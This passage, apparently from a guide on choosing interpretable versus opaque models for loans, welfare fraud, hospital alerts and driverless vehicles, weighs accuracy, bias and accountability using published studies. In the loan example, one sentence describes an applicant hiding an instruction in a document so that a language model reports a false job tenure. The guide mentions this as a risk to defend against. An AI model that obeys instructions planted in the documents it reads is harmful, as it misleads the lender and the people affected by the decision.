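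The language models had evidently learned a great deal about strokes, since their answers alone were enough to build a decent score. But that score was no better than the one doctors already had. The comparison doesn't show whether the language models themselves would have done better than their linear imitations. If a hospital used one of the regressions to make predictions, it would be an interpretable model with weights from an unusual source, rather than a surrogate, and the hospital could check every weight.

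A language model can be a poor judge of credit risk. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) describes one that labeled 81% of applicants for home-equity loans "at risk", when only half belonged in that group. Its accuracy was close to chance, so it must have labeled roughly four in five of the good applicants as risky.

### Letting the language model read and a simple model decide

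A language model can do things that a points score can't, such as finding a start date in an employer's letter. A developer can use it for these tasks and leave the decision to an interpretable model, as several recent designs do.

In *Rule Forest* (2025), a language model writes many yes–no questions about a text, and a scorecard counts the favourable answers. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has a language model compare items in pairs and describe their differences, then uses statistics to identify the features that recur. On artificial cover letters with known features, this method recovered the features much better than asking directly for a list of them. An employer that already uses a language model to pick candidates could use the same comparisons to find out which features raise a candidate's chances.

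A language model can also draft the rules. In *From Prompts to Trees* (2026), it writes a decision tree, which an expert can read in full before anyone uses it. For the home-equity loans, *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* had a language model improve a set of criteria over ten rounds, using 500 past cases. The rubric consists of thresholds that a credit officer can check against a credit report, and its predictions did not lean towards one group. The method still calls the language model once for each applicant, and each call is a possible source of error. Where a criterion is only a threshold on a recorded number, a bank could avoid this by applying it with ordinary software.

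Making the final step interpretable seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *IDEA* (2026), a language model judges named factors and a logistic regression combines them. Replacing the regression with a small neural network raised average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on three datasets, one of them about credit, and no gain was statistically significant. The weak points were in the earlier steps of turning verbal judgements into numbers and handling factors that depend on each other.

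Reading errors deserve most of the attention. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested 14 language models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients. Within one family, the smallest model answered 50.4% correctly and the largest 94.8%. Even at the higher accuracy, a score that needs five facts would have all five right for only 0.948⁵ = 77% of patients, assuming the errors are independent.

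### An example: a loan decided from documents

Suppose the bank keeps its points score, with a pass mark of 100, and uses a language model to fill in the five answers from an applicant's documents. It requires a source for each answer. In December 2026 a man applies, and the system produces this:

| Feature | Extracted answer | Source | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 4 months | Employer's letter: "present role since August 2026" | 5 |
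| Share of card limits in use | 20% | Card statement | 28 |
| Missed payments in the past year | None | Credit report | 24 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 30% | Payslip and loan statement | 17 |
| Time at current address | 6 years | Tenancy agreement | 18 |
| **Total** | | | **92** |

The bank refuses him and sends him the table. He sees at once that the first line is misleading, because the same letter says that he joined the company in March 2022 and was promoted in August. Three years or more in a job earns 30 points, so the correct total is 117 and he should get the loan. An official can confirm this from the letter in a minute. If the language model had made the decision itself, the reasons it gave might have mentioned the four months, but neither he nor the official could have worked out whether correcting the date would change the result.

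The design also rules out some errors. The applicant's name or the style of his covering letter can affect the decision only by changing one of the five answers, and the same five answers always give the same total.

The language model could also overlook a missed payment on the last page of the credit report. The source beside "None" would not reveal the omission, and the applicant is unlikely to complain about a mistake in his favour, so officials need to read a random sample of complete files to find such errors. An applicant could hide an instruction in a document telling the language model to report that he has been in his job for ten years, so the bank should check important answers against records that the applicant did not supply.

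The language model's reading of the files may itself be biased, for example if it treats a promotion as a new job more often for women than for men. The bank can test for this by changing the names and pronouns in several hundred files and comparing the answers the model extracts before and after. It should repeat the test after every update from the supplier.

The choice of features matters most. "Time with current employer" has a right answer that two people can agree on, and defining the feature that way would have kept the bank from refusing this man. If the bank replaced that feature with "seems reliable: yes or no", worth 30 points, the table would look just as clear, but the language model would again be making much of the decision.

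## Deciding, and when to rule out an opaque model

A developer who has followed the steps so far knows how bad a wrong decision could be, which laws apply, how far apart the two best candidates are, and whether people can rely on explanations of the opaque one. The developer still needs a rule for turning these findings into a choice, and at least four are available.

### Four rules that can disagree

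Rudin suggests a law that, for certain high-stakes decisions, would ban the use of an opaque model where an interpretable one performs equally well. Selling an opaque model in that situation could count as a form of false advertising. Rudin concedes that such a law could drive companies away from useful work if it applied too broadly, and offers a weaker one that would require an organisation introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker law may be more practical because a regulator wouldn't have to decide what counts as equal performance, but someone would still have to build the interpretable model.

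The ICO and the Turing Institute allow an opaque model only if the team has weighed its risks, has adequate tools to explain it, and works in an organisation that can run it responsibly. A team could meet these conditions with an opaque model that was no better than a points score, although the ICO separately recommends interpretable techniques where possible.

London's argument about aspirin and lithium leads to a third rule, which is to use the model with the best evidence that it works for its intended purpose, even if nobody understands it. Lukas would use the Regime Index to choose a model according to how stable the field is.

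The rules disagree about the intensive care data that Lukas used to compare a neural network with a logistic regression.

| Rule | Choice for predicting deaths in intensive care | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin's | Opaque model allowed, unless someone builds a better interpretable one | The network's lowest AUC in later years was 0.740, against 0.716 |
| ICO and Turing Institute's | Not settled | Nobody has tested explanations of the network or a hospital's ability to run it |
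| Best validated performance | Network ahead, but unproven | A higher AUC on old records does not show that patients do better |
| Lukas's | Interpretable model | The field scores 4 out of 5, and the network's AUC fell much further |

The network would pass Lukas's direct test on later data with a margin of 0.01 but fail with a margin of 0.05, which Lukas elsewhere treats as clinically significant. But a field that scores 4 gets the simple model without the test, so a hospital that relied on the index could reject a model that would have ranked its patients better.

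Each rule is more useful for one part of the decision than for the whole. Rudin's comparison is a good default, with a margin within which the two models count as equal. The ICO's conditions are a sensible minimum for any opaque model that the comparison doesn't rule out. Both models need evidence from the intended use, and a high Regime Index is a reason to collect that evidence from recent data and to keep collecting it.

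### Grounds for ruling out an opaque model

Any one of five findings should be enough to exclude an opaque model.

A developer should rule out an opaque model if they cannot give the reasons for its decisions that the law requires or that people need to contest them. A US lender in this position has no choice. A benefits agency should also rule out such a model, even if it would flag fewer innocent people, because those it still flagged would not be given a reason they could respond to. An interpretable model with 300 features could be ruled out for the same reason.

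If an interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one, within the margin that the developer set before the test, the opaque model brings extra testing and a greater risk of hidden defects for very little benefit. It may also need more inputs, which people can enter incorrectly. Rudin considers a 1% rate of typing errors in COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. At that rate, 73% of forms would contain at least one error, compared with 5% for a score with five inputs. If a margin of 10 missed patients per 10,000 allows too many people to be missed, the developer should have set a smaller one. Where the test is inconclusive and the decision affects people's rights, the developer should have to justify using the opaque model. If the main danger is instead injury, a missed patient matters as much as a patient harmed by a hidden defect, and the developer has to estimate both harms.

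Ruling out an opaque model makes sense when an error could cause grave or irreversible harm and no independent check would catch it in time. The check has to cover the kind of error that causes the harm. If an opaque model recommends a biopsy, the biopsy will expose a false alarm, but a patient whose tumour the model missed won't get one. An unchecked interpretable model can also kill people, so a developer may have to reject both, though doctors can at least inspect the interpretable one before anyone uses it.

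One reason to rule out an opaque model is that the developer was relying on its explanations and they failed their tests. If an agency's staff used the explanations to look for planted defects and found only 3 of the 20 that involved two features together, the agency cannot cite the explanations as evidence that the model has no such defects. Failure matters less when the developer was not relying on the explanations for anything important. A poor saliency map is no reason to reject a robot's vision system if a laser scanner stops the robot.

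One reason to rule out an opaque model is that the organisation cannot support it. It may have nobody to repeat the tests after retraining, or its contract may not let it test the model on altered cases. Interpretable models also take skill to build, and Rudin accepts that many organisations have no analysts who can do it. But a small council could pay a specialist to build a points score and then have its own staff check individual results. With an opaque model, it would need the specialist for as long as the model was in use.

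### Whether social and demographic data need an interpretable model

The ICO advises against using opaque models on social and demographic data, where bias is likely. Following this advice would rule out an opaque model in many cases before any comparison with an interpretable one. Two Dutch attempts to detect wrongful benefit claims show how much this advice helps.

Amnesty International describes a system that learned from experience, without meaningful human oversight, and flagged non-Dutch nationals more and more often. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. Staff who could understand how the model worked might have noticed how it treated nationality, but they would also have needed the authority to stop it.

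Amsterdam did much of what the ICO recommends. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the city's explainable boosting machine, which used 15 features, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. The model selected benefit applications for investigation, which could involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. When the city tried it on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged.

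Whether this counted as unfair depended on the measure. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch were innocent, against 33.3% of the non-Dutch. Amsterdam chose to equalise the first measure because it wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. It gave some past cases more weight in training, which nearly closed the gap on the test data but made the model worse for full-time parents.

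In the summer of 2023 the city used the corrected model on incoming applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem hardly improved. The city shelved it that November. One likely cause of the extra investigations was that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff had been flagging only about 7% of people. The threshold was therefore probably too low for real applicants.

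An interpretable model can be biased even when a careful team is looking for bias. Amsterdam found the problem by counting mistakes in each group, a check that interpretable models still need and that works equally well on opaque ones. The ICO's advice is still a good default for decisions about individuals, mainly because those individuals need reasons and because a readable model makes it easier to spot a feature that stands in for ethnicity.

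Biological and behavioural data are also hard to separate. A blood test result is biological, but a doctor's decision to order the test is human behaviour, and hospital records contain plenty of both. The ICO tells teams that use both kinds to consider bias as well as safety, and notes that biological data can leave groups out. A strict ban would also exclude an opaque model that made fewer mistakes about every group and gave reliable reasons for its decisions. Such a model may be rare, but a developer who has one should be able to argue for using it.

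### Weighing accuracy against a hidden defect

Where the harm is mainly physical, a rough calculation can help. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of hospitals monitors 50,000 patients a year, and its opaque model misses 15 fewer patients per 10,000 than its interpretable one, or 75 fewer a year. If a timely alert would prevent serious harm for one in five of those patients, the opaque model avoids 15 serious harms a year, or 45 over three years of use.

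Against this, the hospitals should set the harm they would expect from a defect that nobody has noticed, such as the mistake about asthma:

expected harm = chance of a defect × harm per year × years until discovery

| Chance of a defect | Harm per year | Years until discovery | Expected harm | Compared with 45 avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 2 | 12 | The opaque model is better by 33 |
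| 30% | 100 | 2 | 60 | The interpretable model is better by 15 |

With the second row's figures, the two models break even when the chance of a defect is 22.5%, since 0.225 × 100 × 2 = 45. If the hospitals found the defect after one year instead of two, the expected harm in that row would fall to 30 and the opaque model would again be the better choice. Paying to compare predictions with outcomes every few months could therefore change which model is better.

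The interpretable model may have a hidden defect too, and leaving out the expected harm from that defect favours the interpretable model. If its chance of the same defect were 10%, and the defect also took two years to discover, its expected harm would be 20. The difference between the models would then be 60 − 20 = 40, slightly less than the 45 harms avoided, so the opaque model would be the better choice.

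Nobody knows the chance of a defect precisely. Planted defects give some idea of how many the staff would miss, but not of how many exist. It is therefore more honest to work out the break-even chance and judge whether the real chance is likely to be above or below it. The worst case can also be much worse than the average. A 30% chance of 200 harms is an expected 60, but a hospital might reasonably do more to avoid it than to avoid 60 certain harms.

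This sum doesn't account for people's rights. Suppose a benefits agency's opaque model wrongly flagged 15,000 people a year instead of 16,000, but the agency could give none of the 15,000 a true reason. Sparing 1,000 people is worth a good deal, but each of the others is still owed an explanation. The failure to explain would happen every time, so it doesn't belong in a formula about the chance of a defect. The sum is also the same whether 60 harms are spread across the population or all fall on one minority. The agency should treat people's rights as conditions that any model has to meet, and then count mistakes to choose among the models that meet them.

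### Deferring the difficult cases

A developer can also divide the cases between models, or between a model and people. The kidney system built by Pollack and colleagues acts on its interpretable rules only where the evidence for them is strong. Let *p* be the chance that one of the first 100 patients on the list accepts a kidney. Keeping to the list risks losing the kidney, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Leaving the list unnecessarily passes over patients who were entitled to an offer, at an expected cost of β*p*, where β is how bad that is compared with losing a kidney. It is better to keep to the list when

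1 − *p* ≤ β*p*, so *p* ≥ 1/(1 + β)

The researchers set β at 0.5, which puts the threshold at two-thirds. They calculated a 99% confidence interval for *p* for each group of kidneys that the decision tree distinguished. For one group of good kidneys with little scarring, the interval was 0.918 to 0.939. All of it lies above two-thirds, so the tree recommends keeping to the list. For otherwise similar kidneys with more scarring, the interval was 0.486 to 0.710, which includes two-thirds, so the tree makes no recommendation. The rules taken from the random forest work in a similar way. If the tree and the rules conflict, or neither makes a recommendation, the system defers the case.

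On the test data, the system used interpretable rules to decide on 93.5% of kidneys and deferred the other 6.5%. Its average cost per decision was 9.1% higher than that of the opaque model, XGBoost, used alone.

The developer must still decide who or what will handle the deferred cases. In the study, XGBoost handled them and was correct in about 70% of them, but Pollack and colleagues expect that people could handle them in practice. Nobody has tested whether experts would do better. An opaque model may be a reasonable fallback when a kidney is deteriorating by the hour, but it would be a poor one for a benefit claim, because the people with the most doubtful cases would get the least explanation.

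Interpretable rules also let people check a system before it is used. Doctors could review 113 rules instead of 21,574 kidneys. As a trial, the researchers had an AI agent compare the rules with medical literature. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to physicians and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight concerned sudden kidney injury in the donor. Doctors have often turned down kidneys from such donors, but recent studies suggest that many would work well. This is a promising way to find outdated habits in the data, but the trial is weak evidence about these particular rules because the researchers had told the agent to prioritize cases of that kind and the agent chose the literature itself.

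Lukas recommends a different hybrid, in which an opaque model makes the predictions and a simple "gatekeeper" model runs beside it. If their predictions differ greatly, the system stops. This could work for loans, where an officer can take over. It would be dangerous for hospital alerts, where stopping means no alert goes out, so a large difference should bring a nurse to the bedside instead. The gatekeeper can also reduce the benefit of using an opaque model, because the opaque model can only be more accurate where the two differ, and the gatekeeper interrupts it in some of those cases.

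### The option of building nothing

Comparing two models can distract a team from whether it needs either. The Council of Europe has a list of "zero questions" for deciding this:

- Could existing technology or processes deal with the problem better, considering the risk that AI would add?
- Will the system meet the needs of the organisation using it?
- Will its effects be fair across the groups it affects?
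- Are the available data good enough for it to be safe, effective and reasonably free of harmful bias?
- Does the organisation have the people and money to reduce the risks?
- How could someone misuse it, or use it for another purpose?

The Council suggests that the team consider these questions at the start and return to them once it knows more about the possible harms. The Council prefers avoiding a harm, then reducing it, then restoring the person's position and, last, compensating them. The team can avoid all the new harms by building nothing.

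Ruling out a model also leaves existing errors in place. In Amsterdam, staff working without the model had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and dropping the model did not correct that. A team that decides against a model should therefore still examine how people make the decision now.

### Three decisions

#### Flagging benefit claims

Officials can describe such a tool in ways that make its effect hard to judge. A ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) said that the Department for Work and Pensions does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model that picks claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. These statements can both be true, because a review is not a fraud investigation.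 The effect on a claimant depends on whether her payments stop and what she has to prove. The member of Parliament who asked the question had also requested results by protected characteristic, such as race or disability, but the answer included none.

The agency with 400,000 claimants should first stop suspending the payments of flagged claimants. This would protect all 16,000 innocent people among them from losing income while they wait, far more people than any plausible gain in accuracy could protect.

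It should then rule out the opaque model for choosing whom to investigate. Claimants need a reason they can answer, and the explanations failed one of the tests. Fraud also changes quickly. Lukas roughly estimates that a fraud model loses half its advantage over a naive method in less than a year, so the explanation tests would need to be repeated often.

The agency can build a short rule list or points score and pilot it alongside its existing method. It should also check a random sample of claims that neither method flagged, or it will learn only about the kinds of people it already suspects. Before the pilot, it should write down the results that would make it stop, such as more wrongful flags in any group than under the existing method. If the pilot fails, the agency should build no model and improve the existing method instead.

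Some officials will want to keep the model secret so that fraudsters cannot learn its rules. Rudin's reply to this kind of argument is that people can usually game a system only if it measures the wrong things. That is persuasive for credit scores, where paying bills on time makes someone a better borrower, but less so for fraud, where a dishonest claimant can change an answer without becoming honest. The agency could withhold exact thresholds from the public, as far as the law allows, while giving each flagged person the real reasons they were flagged and independent inspectors the whole model.

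#### Hospital deterioration alerts

The hospital's test left open whether the opaque model's lead of 15 patients exceeded the margin of 10.

Each alarm sends a nurse to see the patient in person, which is a good independent check on false alarms. Only routine rounds can catch the patients the model misses, so the hospital must not use the model as a reason to cut those rounds.

The hospital should start with the interpretable model and allow it 100 extra alerts. If these close the gap, a model that doctors and nurses can inspect seems worth the extra staff time. Rudin points out that people cannot easily combine a black box's score with information from outside the database. With a points score, if a daughter tells a nurse that her father is suddenly confused, the nurse can see whether the score already counts confusion.

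Meanwhile, the hospital can run the opaque model on the same patients for a year without showing its results to staff. It should switch if the opaque model's lead exceeds the margin, more alerts cannot close the gap, and the opaque model does at least as well for patients over 85. It also needs the staff and contract rights to keep testing the model. A supplier's own figures would not be enough. In the studies that Lukas collected, a widely used commercial model for sepsis had an AUC of 0.63, against 0.74 for a three-item bedside score, although the two figures may not come from the same patients.

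#### Pedestrian detection

No interpretable model recognises people in camera images nearly as well as a neural network. Leslie calls this the "interpretability wall". An explanation also wouldn't help a person in the road at the moment the network has to recognise them. The decision to use the network therefore depends on whether an independent check would catch its mistakes.

The company can use the network in its warehouse robot because the laser scanner acts as a check. A check that simple would not work on a city street. The developer should allow the network to drive only at speeds and on roads where tests show that the whole system is safe enough. If there are no such roads, the developer should rule out both the opaque model and the driverless vehicle. It could still build automatic emergency braking, which adds a check to a car that keeps its human driver.

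The ICO wants developers to give safety and performance a lot of weight when they choose a model that detects people in camera images. Developers should also count missed detections separately for children, wheelchair users and people with different skin colours, because the training images may include few people from some of these groups. Accident investigators need recordings of what the cameras saw and what the network reported.

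### The record and what should reopen the choice

The ICO wants teams to document how they came to choose an opaque model. Leslie also asks for an "interpretability action plan", which sets out how and when the team will develop its explanations, how it will deliver them to people, and who is responsible for each task. A team that chooses an interpretable model needs a record too, since it may have given up some accuracy. The record should let an outsider repeat the reasoning:

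- the harm ratings, including those for the worst-affected group;
- the margin, and the date on which the team set it;
- every candidate, with the hours spent on it and its results;
- the explanation tests, including failures;
- the answers to the zero questions, and the reasons for rejecting each alternative;
- the conditions of use, such as continued rounds or a speed limit;
- the name of the person who made the decision, and the date of the next review.

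A detailed public record can still mislead. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry for Amsterdam's fraud model, lists the data, the impact assessments and three stages of human checking, and marks the model as out of use since September 2023. Yet the entry, last changed in September 2025, still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff do. It leaves out the pilot's results, which led the city to stop. Another city that read the entry could easily decide to copy the model.

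The team should reconsider its choice of model if performance drifts. It can compare predictions with outcomes for each group every quarter, and decide in advance how large a decline would prompt this, such as a fall in AUC larger than the original margin. The Council of Europe warns that changes in the law, in people's behaviour or in how staff record data can make a model less accurate. Retraining may fix this, but Lukas points out that it can also reverse predictions for individual people, so the team should count those reversals each time it retrains the model.

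A new use needs a new decision, even if the model stays the same. The Council's example is a face recognition system used first to check people's identity and then to find petty criminals at a concert. A bank's loan score might be acceptable for setting a credit limit but not for screening tenants, who could lose a home. The team should rate the harm again before anyone shares the model's output with another department.

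A better interpretable model is also a reason to reconsider the choice. Someone should repeat the comparison at least once a year with current methods, and if an interpretable candidate now falls within the margin, the opaque model is no longer justified. An opaque model can also become justified at the same review if its explanations now pass tests they failed before.

When a review finds a defect, replacing the model helps only future cases. The organisation should keep each person's inputs, the result and the version of the model that produced it, for as long as the law allows. It can then find the people the defect affected, decide their cases again and repay what they lost.
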